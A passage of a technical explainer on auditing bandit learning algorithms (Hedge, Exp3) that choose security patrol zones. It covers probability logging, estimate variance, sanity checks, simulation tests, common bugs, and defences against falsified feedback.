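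Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, recommend recording the action and its probability at the moment of decision. Their system chose news stories for the MSN homepage, where editors sometimes overrode its choice. If the log pairs the editor's choice with the system's probability, the estimates are wrong. When they simulated this for 10% of the decisions, the predicted performance was off by a factor of three, compared with an error of at most 5% for correct data. A supervisor who diverts a patrol causes the same problem, so the log should mark such rounds.

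Late results can also make the log misleading. An interception is logged at once, but a theft may not be discovered until the next stocktake. Agarwal and colleagues wait the same fixed time after every action before using its result.

If nobody recorded the probabilities, the defender may be able to estimate them from the logged choices. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, a study of how a regulator could audit shops' pricing algorithms, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) suggest using the frequency of each price within a time window as its probability. This works if the learning rate is low enough for the probabilities to change little in that window. It works poorly for neglected zones, because a zone that gets one patrol in 258 rounds is visited only about twice even in a window of 500.

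They also handle actions with zero probability, by assuming the worst result compatible with the data. If zone 8 was closed to patrols for 500 rounds, the defender would credit it with a reward of 1 in each round, adding 500 to the zone's estimated total.

### How uncertain the estimate is

The uncertainty follows from the probabilities in three steps.

1. In one round, the estimate for a zone is r/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its variance is r²(1/p − 1), which is at most 1/p.
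2. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, the next round's error averages zero. Errors in different rounds are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up.
3. If every probability is at least γ/K, each round adds at most K/γ, so the variance of the total is at most TK/γ.

For zone 5 in the example above, the standard deviation is about 360, so a 95% interval for the regret of 800 runs from about 100 to 1,500.

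The standard deviation is largest for a zone that the patrol neglects throughout but where it would have done well. This is also the failure an audit most needs to detect. Subtracting 1/2 from each reward before dividing, then adding it back in every round, halves the upper limit on the standard deviation.

| γ | Expected visits to the most neglected zone, at least | Standard deviation, at most | With 1/2 subtracted | Regret bound |
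|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 39 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,070 |
| 0.1 | 125 | 890 | 450 | 1,880 |
| 0.3 | 375 | 520 | 260 | 5,210 |
| 0.7 | 875 | 340 | 170 | None |

At γ = 0.031, the standard deviation can be larger than the regret bound, so an auditor may be unable to tell a working learner from a broken one. Exploring more, by raising γ to 0.1, nearly halves the standard deviation, but the maximum loss from uniform choices rises from 271 to 875. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) similarly proposes modifying good pricing algorithms so that they collect enough data for an audit, with little reduction in performance.

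Versions of Exp3 without uniform choices are harder to audit. If a zone has probability 0.0001 in each of 10,000 rounds, there is a 37% chance that the patrol never goes there. In that case, the zone's estimated total reward is 0, and so is the standard deviation calculated from the observed rewards, which makes the estimate look certain. The logged probabilities give a safer upper limit on the standard deviation, the square root of Σ(1/p_t(a) − 1).

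Even with plenty of data, the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow. Lefortier and colleagues tested theirs on millions of online ads that each showed two products. The true value was 1, but the estimate was 0.931, with a 99% interval of 0.883 to 0.979. Very large weights are so rare that a log often contains too few of them, which makes the estimate too low.

A defender who repeats the audit every week will also get more false alarms than a single 95% interval suggests. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) gives intervals that stay valid however often the defender checks.

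### Are the logged probabilities right?

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) warns that systems may record the probabilities incorrectly. A small error matters a great deal when the probability is small, because the audit divides by that probability. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes several checks.

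- **Visits.** Add up a zone's logged probabilities and compare the sum with the number of visits. If the probability was always 1/8, there should be 1,250 visits, with a standard deviation of 33.
- **Inverse probabilities.** In each round, take 1/p if the patrol went to the zone and 1/(1 − p) if it didn't. The average should be close to 2.
- **Replay.** Use the logged seed and probabilities to repeat each draw, and check that it gives the recorded zone.

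The two statistical checks can miss errors that cancel out. Replay is more thorough but creates a security risk. Agarwal and colleagues seed each draw with an event key and an application identifier, which is convenient for debugging news recommendations. An attacker who could work out a patrol program's seeds and probabilities would know where the patrol was going. The defender should derive the seeds from a secret key and share the seeds only with people who need them.

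### Four tests before deployment

In a simulation the defender knows every loss, so the true regret is available for comparison. These tests use 8 zones and 10,000 rounds.

- **Alternating losses.** Zones 1 to 4 follow zone A in the sequence that defeated follow the leader, and zones 5 to 8 follow zone B.
- **Constant losses.** Every zone has the same loss in every round.
- **One good zone.** Zone 5 always has a loss of 0 and the others always have a loss of 1.
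- **A switch.** Zone 2 is the only zone with a loss of 0 for 3,000 rounds, then zone 6 is for the remaining 7,000.

| Test | Regret of Hedge, η = 0.041 | Mean regret of Exp3, γ = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating losses | 51 | About 5 |
| Constant losses | 0 | 0 |
| One good zone | 51 | About 790 |
| A switch | 51 | About 700 |

The figures for Hedge should match closely in every run if the program adds up expected losses instead of drawing a zone. Exp3's results vary between runs, with a standard deviation of about 50 on the alternating test, so the defender should average them over many runs. In the switch test, Hedge should move to zone 6 around round 6,000, when the two zones' totals are equal. Exp3 should also move at about that time, but chance can make it several hundred rounds early or late.

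With constant losses, Hedge's probabilities should stay at exactly 1/8. Exp3's may drift, but its regret is still 0.

The defender should also run the audit on the simulated bandit logs. Each zone's estimated total, averaged over many runs, should match its true total.

### Common faults and their signs

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Losses left in pounds, with a range of £800 | On the alternating test, Hedge's regret is about 5,000 |
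| Losses divided by the £800 range twice | With one good zone, Hedge's regret is about 8,400 |
| Rewards entered as losses | With one good zone, Hedge avoids it and has a regret of almost 10,000 |
| Weights stuck at zero | After the switch, Hedge never moves to zone 6 and its regret is about 4,050 |
| Exp3's rewards not divided by their probabilities | With one good zone, Exp3's regret is about 2,000 |
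| Probabilities logged after the update | Replayed draws don't match, and some estimates may be enormous |
| Patrols diverted without a note in the log | Visits don't match the logged probabilities |
| Predictable random seeds | Restarting the program produces the same patrols |

The switch test with η = 0.041 reveals stuck weights only if the program uses single precision. If the program uses double precision, the defender can repeat the test with η = 0.5.

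Logging the probabilities after the update causes the largest errors in the loss-based version of Exp3, where a single loss can cut a rarely chosen zone's probability more than a thousandfold. If the zone's probability was 0.001 at the draw, an audit that used the updated probability would estimate a loss of 1 as about 1.35 million instead of 1,000.

Checks on the probabilities can all miss predictable seeds, because the visits still have the right frequencies. If cameras cover all the zones, the defender can compare the patrol's actual losses with the expected losses under the logged probabilities. If the attacker can't predict the draws, there is at most a 5% chance that the actual losses will exceed the expected losses by more than 122.

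### When someone falsifies the feedback

An audit can't detect false rewards, because it adds up the same false records the learner used. For example, a bribed guard might report a quiet night, or an intruder might alter a sensor's readings.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) prove that small changes to the observed losses can steer any no-regret bandit learner. Their attacker sees each choice and its loss, and can alter the loss before the learner sees it. The learner ends up choosing the attacker's preferred action in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while the average change per round also shrinks to zero. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses, only how fast its regret grows. In one simulation of a million rounds, an average change of about 0.01 per round raised Exp3's use of an inferior action from 1.5% to 98.5%.

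The regret guarantee does not rule this out, because it applies to the losses the learner receives. If those losses make zone 3 look best, a good learner will choose zone 3. Low regret on the true losses would not rule it out either. Suppose one zone has a loss of 0.99 in every round and another a loss of 1. A patrol that always goes to the worse zone has a regret of only 100 over 10,000 rounds, well within Exp3's bound. An attacker may care much more about where the patrol goes than about this small difference in loss.

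Rarely visited zones are the weak point because each visit counts for so much in the estimate. If the patrol goes to a zone once in 258 rounds, changing a single reward from 1 to 0 lowers the zone's estimated total by 258. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain that this amplification helps only an attacker who acts after seeing the learner's choice. An attacker who must commit to the changes beforehand rarely gets to use them in such a zone, and on average this rarity cancels the amplification.

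Robust algorithms limit the damage if the defender knows an upper bound C on the total falsification. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, by C. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, proposes ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that adds a bonus to a zone's reward when the patrol visits it with a lower probability than on any earlier visit. The bonus makes up for rewards that an attacker may have hidden. Over the whole game, the bonuses add up to at most CK ln(K/γ), which is 444 for the defender with γ = 0.031 and C = 10, enough to protect against ten completely false reports. The regret is of order √(KT ln K) + KC ln T.

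Di and Gu's algorithm covers linear bandits, in which d numbers describe each action and the action's reward is a weighted sum of them. Falsification adds regret of order dC, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better. With eight unrelated zones, d is about 8, so each false report can lose the learner several rounds' worth of reward.

The problem is much harder without a known limit. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) discusses an earlier result for linear bandits, which shows that if an algorithm that doesn't know C has regret of at most R on honest data, an attacker can force regret proportional to T with falsification of order R/d. The attacker therefore needs less falsification when the algorithm does better on honest data. Guessing too high a limit is safe but worsens the regret bound.

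Ma and Zhou also tested ExpRb. It resisted better than Exp3 but still chose the attacker's action in half to nearly all of a million rounds, depending on the test and the assumed limit on falsification. The attacker always exceeded that limit, so these results don't contradict ExpRb's guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only regret, and Ma and Zhou left open how to stop an attacker who wants to promote one action.

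A defender can also check the reports against an independent source, such as a stocktake or a second sensor. Random checks easily miss a few false reports. If ten of 10,000 reports are false, checking 500 at random has only a 40% chance of finding any of them. It makes more sense to concentrate on rarely visited zones, where each report has the most influence. At γ = 0.031, the least visited zone may have only about 39 reports, few enough to check them all.
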